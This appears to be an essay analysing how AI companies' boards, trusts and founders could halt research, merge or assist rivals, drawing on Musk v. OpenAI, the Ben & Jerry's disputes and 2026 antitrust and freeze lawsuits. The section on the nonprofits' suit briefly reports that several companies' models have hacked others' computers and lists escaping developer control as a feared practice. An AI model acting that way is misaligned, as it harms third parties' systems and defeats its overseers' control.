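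OpenAI had good evidence of what Musk knew. Altman sent him draft terms for the capped-profit company in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. In September 2020, Musk complained publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Musk replied that OpenAI had changed gradually, and that he learned the full extent of the change only in 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion.

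Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Gonzalez Rogers suggested he would struggle to win. Appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact, and the question of when Musk learned of the alleged breach is mostly factual.

Musk established standing as a donor but lost because he sued too late. No court has decided whether his gifts created a trust, whether OpenAI breached it or whether Microsoft helped OpenAI breach it. An attorney general who sued over OpenAI's purpose would not face the same argument about what Musk knew in 2021.

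The time limit makes it hard to sue over gradual change. A donor who sues after the first small step will have trouble proving a breach, but may miss the deadline by waiting for clearer proof. A board's sudden decision to halt research or give away a model would not raise this problem, because the date of the breach would be obvious.

The suit made OpenAI disclose a lot, including details of its profit cap. According to Gonzalez Rogers's January order, the cap was "north of $250 billion" in total. Microsoft could receive up to $20 billion on its first $1 billion, $12 billion on its next $2 billion and, initially, $60 billion on the $10 billion it invested in 2023. The last two limits are six times the investment, which fits Altman's remark that the cap had fallen to single digits.

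### Ben & Jerry's independent board

Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 under a merger agreement that gave the brand its own board. The board's independent directors chose their own successors, as Anthropic's trustees do, and Unilever could not easily remove them. The board was responsible for the social mission and the integrity of the brand, while Unilever ran the finances and operations. The board could make some decisions itself, whereas Anthropic's Trust has to work through the directors it elects.

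Ben & Jerry's and Unilever kept their disagreements private for two decades. But in July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank and would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. The decision is a rare example of a mission body taking a drastic step that the company's owner, in this case Unilever, opposed.

Unilever's shares fell by 8% in the first week and by more than a fifth over six months, Gioino reports, and the company lost between $20 billion and $26 billion in market value. Seven American states sold pension-fund holdings in the company worth almost $1 billion in total.

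The boycott probably did not cause all of the lost value. The states' sales came to only about 4% or 5% of it, and investors were also unhappy about Unilever's failed bid, which became public in January 2022, for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer-health business. Still, the dispute did real damage to Unilever, even though Ben & Jerry's was only one of the hundreds of brands it owned.

A federal judge dismissed a lawsuit by shareholders who argued that Unilever had misled American investors by not immediately telling them about the boycott decision, according to JTA's *Unilever wins pensioner shareholder case over Ben and Jerry's Israel boycott*.

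In June 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights to sell Ben and Jerry's ice cream in Israel and the West Bank. The brand's independent board sued within days, but a federal judge refused an injunction that August. The two sides settled in December, and the sales continued.

Fried told Gioino that the directors "could do whatever they wanted", however much it cost Unilever. He and Reiter call the result a spectacular failure, because the directors hurt investors and also made permanent the sales they had wanted to end. Fried and Reiter are right about the outcome, but it depended heavily on timing. The licence ran until the end of 2022, so Unilever had almost a year and a half to find a way around the decision and used about eleven months of it. An owner would have no time to do this if a board gave the company's best model to a rival on the day of the vote.

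### The second lawsuit and the separation from Unilever

The independent directors sued again in November 2024, in their own name and the company's. They accused Unilever of breaking the merger agreement by censoring Ben & Jerry's statements, including calls for a ceasefire in Gaza. They later added that Unilever had forced out a chief executive who supported Ben & Jerry's activism. Unilever denied the censorship and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily.

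While the case was pending, Unilever separated its ice-cream business, including Ben & Jerry's, into The Magnum Ice Cream Company in 2025, keeping a stake of just under 20%. That December the independent board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, lost her position, and the suit expanded to cover new eligibility rules for directors. Mittal sued both companies for defamation, alleging they had vilified her for supporting Palestinian rights. Magnum has accused her of abusive and discriminatory behaviour, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026).

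The Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the brand's charitable arm, joined the suit in March 2026. The foundation said Magnum had stopped funding it, while Magnum said it remained committed to funding the foundation.

On August 21, 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth (Stempel, 2026, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*). He held that under the merger agreement neither the independent directors nor the foundation could sue on the company's behalf, even over appointing and removing directors. He acknowledged that this was "in tension with" the authority the agreement gave the board (Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*). But the agreement's list of the board's powers was exhaustive and did not include a right to sue for the company.

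A derivative suit could not have filled the gap, because the only stockholders were the companies that the directors wanted to sue.

The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules. They can also sue on their own behalf over the $2.5 million for Ben & Jerry's and the $2 million for Palestinian almond farmers that Unilever had promised in the 2022 settlement. Castel did not decide whether Unilever had censored anyone.

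Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the foundation entirely. Co-founder Ben Cohen said the company had appointed the directors improperly and was undermining the mission, while a spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*).

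### The two cases compared

| | Musk v. OpenAI | Ben & Jerry's v. Unilever |
|---|---|---|
| Right to sue | Yes, as a donor who said he had given for a specific purpose | Not for the company, but yes for some of the directors' own claims |
| Request for an early injunction | Refused after about three months | Refused after about seven weeks, in the 2022 suit |
| Time from suit to main ruling | 21 months | 21 months, in the 2024 suit |
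| Remedy still available | None unless an appeal succeeds | $4.5 million in payments and a challenge to the eligibility rules |
| Ruling on whether the defendant betrayed the mission | None | None |

Musk had a right to sue but waited too long. The Ben & Jerry's directors acted much sooner, but most of their claims belonged to a company they could not represent. Their defeat shows designers of mission bodies that a judge might not infer a right to sue from a right to oversee. But the ruling interprets one unusual contract, and another agreement could expressly grant the right to sue.

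### What a court could do within days

Judges can act faster than they did in these cases. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within a day. The order normally lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can then consider a longer injunction. But to get the order, a plaintiff needs a clear right to sue and good evidence on the day they file. Gonzalez Rogers gave little weight to news articles, so a person who learned of a board's plan from the press would probably need a document or a witness from inside the company.

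A dissenting director of the OpenAI Foundation would be better placed to sue than Musk was. Under the reasoning in *Holt*, the director could probably sue without having donated anything, and could show the judge the board's papers. An attorney general who heard of the plan in time could sue too. Either would still have to prove that the majority was betraying the mission.

The type of decision also affects the chances of an injunction. Because handing over a model is irreversible, a judge with doubts might delay the transfer for two weeks to hear both sides. If a board halted training, most of the harm would be lost money, which courts usually expect damages to repair. A plaintiff would find it hardest to force an unwilling board to halt, because judges are more cautious about ordering a company to change course than about keeping things as they are.

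Without an early court order, whoever controls the company can keep acting while the case goes on. OpenAI finished its reorganisation before Musk's trial, and Ben & Jerry's had a new parent company and had lost its independent chair before Castel ruled. A board that acted within days would have the same advantage over anyone who sued to stop it.

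## The four decisions compared across the companies

Five directors at OpenAI Group, four at Anthropic or one man at SpaceX could lawfully stop their company's most advanced research and give the results to a competitor. A merger needs more people to agree at OpenAI and Anthropic, and nobody at any of the three companies can authorise an attack on a rival. SpaceX, which owns xAI, is the example of a founder-controlled lab here, and the results for Meta would be much the same.

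The table gives the smallest number of people who would have to agree, assuming every director and trustee votes and each group decides by simple majority. "Block" means a veto held by someone other than whoever makes the decision. The table omits antitrust agencies because they can challenge a deal at any of the companies.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Halt and assist a rival:** order | 5 of 9 OpenAI Group directors | 4 of 7 directors | Musk |
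| Block | A majority of the safety committee, probably only for the transfer of a model | Nobody | Nobody |
| **Buy a rival for cash:** order | 5 of 9 directors | 4 of 7 directors | Musk |
| Block | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| **Merge into a rival:** order | 6 people who sit on both boards, plus Microsoft's votes | 6 founders and directors | Musk |
| Block | 6 of 11 Foundation directors | 4 of 7 founders | Musk |
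| **Cut rivals off:** order | Probably the chief executive | Probably the chief executive | Musk |
| Block | 5 of 9 directors | 4 of 7 directors | Nobody |
| **Disrupt a rival unlawfully:** order | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Block | 1 person who can get a court order in time | The same | The same |
| **Replace a majority of the board** | 6 of 11 Foundation directors | 3 of 4 trustees | Musk |
| **Sue over a halt** | 1 holder of 2% of the stock, or 1 attorney general | 1 holder of $2 million of stock | Holders of 3% of the stock |
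| **Sue over a crime** | 1 stockholder, or the injured rival | 1 stockholder, or the injured rival | Holders of 3% of the stock, or the injured rival |

Absences would lower some of these numbers. Under Delaware's default quorum rules, three directors could win a vote at OpenAI Group or Anthropic. But if three of OpenAI Group's nine directors approved a halt while four were absent, the board might reverse the decision at its next meeting.

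The merger figures count each person once, even if they hold two positions. All nine OpenAI Group directors also sit on the Foundation's board, so the same six directors could approve a merger on both boards. They would still need a stockholder majority. In October 2025, the Foundation and Microsoft together held 53% of the votes, assuming one vote per share, but later share sales may have reduced their combined share to below half.

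A single stockholder with enough stock can sue at any of the three companies. At OpenAI's June 2026 valuation, 2% was worth about $17 billion, so Anthropic's listing has made it by far the easiest of the three to sue over a halt.

### Counting the votes at Anthropic

Anthropic has the most complicated arrangement. The number of people needed to make a decision, such as halting its own work and assisting a rival, depends on who supports it first.

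- **Directors.** If four of the seven already favour the plan, they can approve it without consulting the trustees, the founders or the investors, apart from any notice they owe the Trust before transferring a model.
- **Trustees.** If the whole board opposes the plan, three of the four trustees can remove the Trust's four directors and elect people likely to support it. The new directors could then outvote the other three. This takes seven people, three trustees and four directors.
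- **Founders.** Four founders can fill the three remaining seats, but they need one of the Trust's directors for a majority. If they elected three of their own number, the total would be five people.
- **Founders and employees.** Four founders could also try to overrule the Trust, but they would need an employee majority of unknown size, which might mean thousands of people.

The trustees' route has two weak points. Two of the four trustees can block it, because a tied vote changes nothing, and the additional approval required for one of the Trust's seats could leave the board tied.

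Four founders can supply the stockholder majority for a merger. If the Amodeis are among them, they also supply two of the four board votes needed, so with two other directors, six people can carry both votes.

Even a small board can be unlikely to agree on a halt. Suppose each of Anthropic's seven directors independently has a 20% chance of favouring one. The chance that at least four favour it is about 3%, while a sole controller with the same leaning would order it 20% of the time. If the chance is 60% for each director and for the controller, the board approves the halt 71% of the time and the controller orders it 60% of the time. Real directors influence one another, which narrows the gap, but a board is still less likely than a sole controller to make an unusual decision until most of its members lean towards it.

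### Slowing down alone in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training in the autumn of 2026, and neither needed a vote of its stockholders to do it.

In September, Florida's attorney general, who had sued OpenAI over the safety of ChatGPT, asked a judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Florida has no part in OpenAI's governance. After the request, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards in place, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The request was still pending in mid-November.

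Anthropic's delay became public on November 30. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using that model to improve later ones.

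These steps go further than Anthropic's prospectus had suggested five weeks earlier. Mowshowitz had read it to mean that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators but make everything else depend on the rest of the industry. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic also warns in the prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A buyer of the shares would therefore struggle to argue that the company had not disclosed a reason it might slow down.

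Investors took the news calmly. The shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading, according to Parekh (2026) in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. One morning's price is weak evidence, though, and Anthropic can keep selling its existing models during a six-week delay. A permanent halt would leave it with hundreds of billions of dollars in computing bills and no new products.

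Neither company gave anything to a competitor. Dario Amodei still opposes a general pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Amodei cannot guarantee this by himself. As chief executive he could probably suspend a training run, but four directors could order him to resume it.

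Chief executives also make many of the smaller decisions. Stokel-Walker reports that under OpenAI's safety framework, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, after advice from an internal group. The Foundation's safety committee can then stop the release. Law professor Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement in Anthropic's prospectus for such decisions to go to its board.

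In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry set its own pace at all. He points out that Amodei called for a slowdown while his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, which is why he opposes self-regulation. This is a fair criticism of relying on voluntary delays, but a weaker one of Amodei's November essay, which mostly asks for laws.

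Amodei proposes five elements for federal legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and government power over the pace of the most advanced training. The speed limit would require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, several times longer than the wait Anthropic has adopted. He wants states to remain free to go further in most areas, and says that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from liability for harm.

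A law like this would let an agency block training at all three companies in the table, including SpaceX, where nobody can currently stop Musk. It would also remove much of the competitive disadvantage of slowing down, since every American rival would face the same wait. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei on state laws and liability, but considers even the best practices Anthropic hopes to spread "woefully inadequate". He worries that a company racing to the front to set a good example also makes its competitors race.

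### Why a joint slowdown carries more legal risk

If slowing down alone is expensive, an agreement among the leading companies looks like the obvious answer. The difficulty is antitrust law.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so a plaintiff has to prove an agreement between separate companies. A company that decides by itself to stop training has made no such agreement. Section 2 does cover a company acting alone, but mainly one that uses improper means to gain or keep a monopoly, and a company that halts training gives its competitors an advantage. If Anthropic stopped alone, its customers could switch to OpenAI or Google, but an agreement by all three to stop would leave customers without a better alternative, which is the kind of harm the Act is meant to prevent.

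A good motive does not necessarily protect an agreement between companies from competition law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered an engineers' society that forbade its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The court refused to consider whether competition was bad for public safety, because Congress had already chosen competition. AI companies could distinguish their case by making a narrower agreement, such as one to adopt a shared safety test that each applies to its own models. A bare agreement to improve models more slowly looks much more like the engineers' rule.

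Subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini brought such a claim on September 18, 2026. The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, is based on events six days earlier, when Amodei published his first essay on slowing down and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed. According to AsiaOne's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable. They also cite a July statement by employees of several labs about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

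The plaintiffs object that the companies chose to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They do not object to any company slowing down by itself. They also accept that the companies may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. American law generally protects such requests, even when competitors make them together.

The plaintiffs' case is weak on whether the companies agreed to slow down. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required antitrust complaints to contain facts that suggest an agreement, not merely similar behaviour. Four executives said publicly that slowing down was a good idea, but those statements were not promises to one another to do it. The later delays add little evidence of an agreement, since OpenAI announced its pause after Florida went to court and Anthropic gave its own security reasons for its delay. The suit looks likely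 to fail unless the plaintiffs find private messages with stronger evidence of an agreement.

Even so, it shows why lawyers would be nervous about a signed pact. A successful antitrust plaintiff receives three times their loss. Suppose a court found that a slowdown had made a $20 monthly subscription worth 10% less for a year. Each subscriber would have lost $24 and could recover $72, or $720 million in total for ten million subscribers. The companies could afford this sum, but other customers could sue too.

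Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. The waiver has little support in Washington. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would support an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an antitrust shield, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. On the left, Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the request a ruse and proposes structured safety talks instead.

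Companies may not need an antitrust waiver for everything they want to do together. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether an agreement to slow down for safety needs special protection, and suggested one possible answer, that existing antitrust principles are enough. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room to work together on safety than the waiver debate suggests.

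Companies can ask the Justice Department to review a proposed arrangement and say whether it would sue. They can also register a joint research venture, which limits private plaintiffs to their actual losses. Neither option gives complete protection, because a favourable letter from the department does not bind subscribers. Both suit joint safety research much better than a promise to stop competing.

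A decision to halt and assist a rival could violate the Sherman Act, depending on whether the board makes a deal with the rival. A board that stops its own training and publishes its safety research has made no such deal. But if it signs a contract to leave the market in return for a share of the rival's profits, it comes close to what the Act forbids, however worried its directors were about AI.

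### The suit to make every company stop

Four nonprofits sued in San Francisco on November 12, 2026, eight weeks after the subscribers sued over an alleged slowdown. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI want a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models.

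They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a claim about harm to the health or comfort of the whole community. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves;
- developing AGI or superintelligence;
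- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The hacking claim looks the most promising, since breaking into computers is already illegal and several companies' models have done it. The plaintiffs will find it harder to identify a law against trying to build AGI. They may also have trouble with standing, because since 2004 private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. California's Supreme Court has let an organisation count staff time it diverted to fighting a practice, which might help these groups. Even a judge who accepted all this might be unwilling to halt a large industry, and could choose a narrower order about testing or security.

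If the nonprofits did win, all five companies would stop under court order, without making the promises to one another that make a joint slowdown legally risky. Who controlled each board would also no longer matter, since Musk and Anthropic's directors would all have to obey the order.

The nonprofits sued the OpenAI Foundation as well as OpenAI Group, so they are asking a court to restrain the body responsible for keeping the company to its mission. Eight states that sued OpenAI in October want a similar but narrower order, which would bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values.

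### Whether mission bodies make drastic action easier

The Trust and the Foundation protect directors from investors who are angry about a halt, but a company can have that protection without a mission body. Musk's votes protect SpaceX's directors from outside investors even more completely, as long as the directors agree with him.

These companies also have a lawful purpose besides profit. That purpose adds less than it seems to when directors only order a halt, because the business judgment rule already protects honest directors. It matters more if they have to justify giving a valuable model to a competitor for free.

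Just three trustees or six Foundation directors can replace most of a board, whereas persuading thousands of stockholders might take months. But they can only choose who makes the decisions, and the new directors might refuse the plan after reading the company's contracts.

Mission bodies add people who can say no, but whether this makes drastic action harder depends on the action. The Foundation can refuse a sale of OpenAI Group, and its safety committee can stop a release. Anthropic's Trust can reject one kind of argument for going ahead with a risky model. Almost all of these powers restrain a company that wants to release a product or sell itself, and none lets anyone veto a halt. They do make a merger harder, which is why a merger takes at least six people at OpenAI and only one at SpaceX.

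A better reason for doubt is that these bodies can seldom give orders and may be slow to use the powers they have. The Trust has left board seats empty for months. To replace OpenAI Group's board, the Foundation would need the votes of several of its own directors who also sit on that board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that people who serve on both boards would find it hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

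Employees and suppliers are a bigger obstacle than any of the formal vetoes. They can refuse to cooperate at every company, including one whose founder holds all the votes. The autumn delays did not test whether they would, because nobody's job, shares or supply contract was in serious danger. In 2023, OpenAI's employees thought all three were in danger, and most of them threatened to quit.

On balance, the Trust and the Foundation make a halt more feasible when most directors already want one. They also make it possible to impose one on unwilling executives, which nobody can do at SpaceX. But SpaceX's controller could bring about a halt faster than anyone at the other two companies if he wanted one.

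The mission bodies have very little effect on a decision to cut off rivals. A trustee or Foundation director might not hear of it until a customer complained. The people who could reverse it would have to care more about fair competition than about the company's success, and they were not chosen for that reason.

### Unlawful disruption

The approvals counted above can't make a crime legal. If all seven directors, four trustees and every founder approved a break-in at a competitor's data centre, it would be as illegal as if an engineer had acted alone. Their approval wouldn't legalise an unlawful pact between competitors either. A mission to protect humanity is no defence under the Sherman Act, which carries criminal penalties, though prosecutors mostly use them against secret cartels.

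A small group could attempt an attack without formal approval if it included an executive willing to give the order and a few engineers with the right access. Each of them would risk prison, and an instruction from the chief executive would not excuse them. Staff would therefore have a much stronger reason to refuse than they would with a lawful halt, where the worst they would risk is losing money or their jobs.

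A mission body can help against a covert operation only if someone tells it about the plan, and the rules on notifying the Trust and the attorneys general do not cover such operations. A worried employee at Anthropic could still tell a trustee, and three trustees could remove directors who had tolerated the plan. An employee at SpaceX could tell a director, who could not dismiss Musk. Going to the police would probably be more effective for both employees.

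A strong sense of mission may make this kind of crime more tempting. Directors who want profits have little to gain from sabotage that could destroy their company, but directors who believe a competitor is about to cause a catastrophe might think it worth the risk. No board is known to have considered such sabotage, and the mission would not help directors in court if they went ahead with it.

### Whether guardians should have stronger powers

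Tallarita argues that a company with a serious social purpose must restrain both its investors and its executives. In November 2026 he and Frazier discussed how a commitment to safety could last when it conflicts sharply with profit. His argument suggests a need for stronger guardians than Anthropic has. A trust designed to restrain executives directly would probably need a veto over dangerous releases, its own technical staff and an express right to sue on the company's behalf. The trustees could then act on a safety problem without first finding four new directors.

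Jesse Fried objects that such people would be free to do what they liked and very hard to remove. In Fortune (2026) he said that the OpenAI Foundation's directors are not "really constrained any more than the directors were constrained in 2023". He doesn't expect them to do anything extreme soon, since Altman selected the current board. But he worries about their successors, because an arrangement like this has to work for decades, and he thinks Ben & Jerry's shows how badly it can go once congenial directors have left.

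Fried's objection is strongest against a power to give orders. If guardians could order a company to hand its best model to a competitor, a bad decision could not be reversed. A veto over releases is safer, because the company can release the model later if the guardians were wrong. But a veto has no built-in limit on how often guardians can use it. If they blocked every new model for two years, the effect would be the same as ordering a halt, and the company would still owe its suppliers for the computers.

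Somebody therefore needs the power to remove the guardians, but it is hard to find anyone suitable. Anthropic has given that power to its founders and employees, who would lose a great deal of money in a halt. A state attorney general has no shares to protect, but can usually act only if the guardians have broken the law or betrayed their purpose. That would not cover the case Fried fears most, in which the guardians honestly follow their mission and ruin the company.
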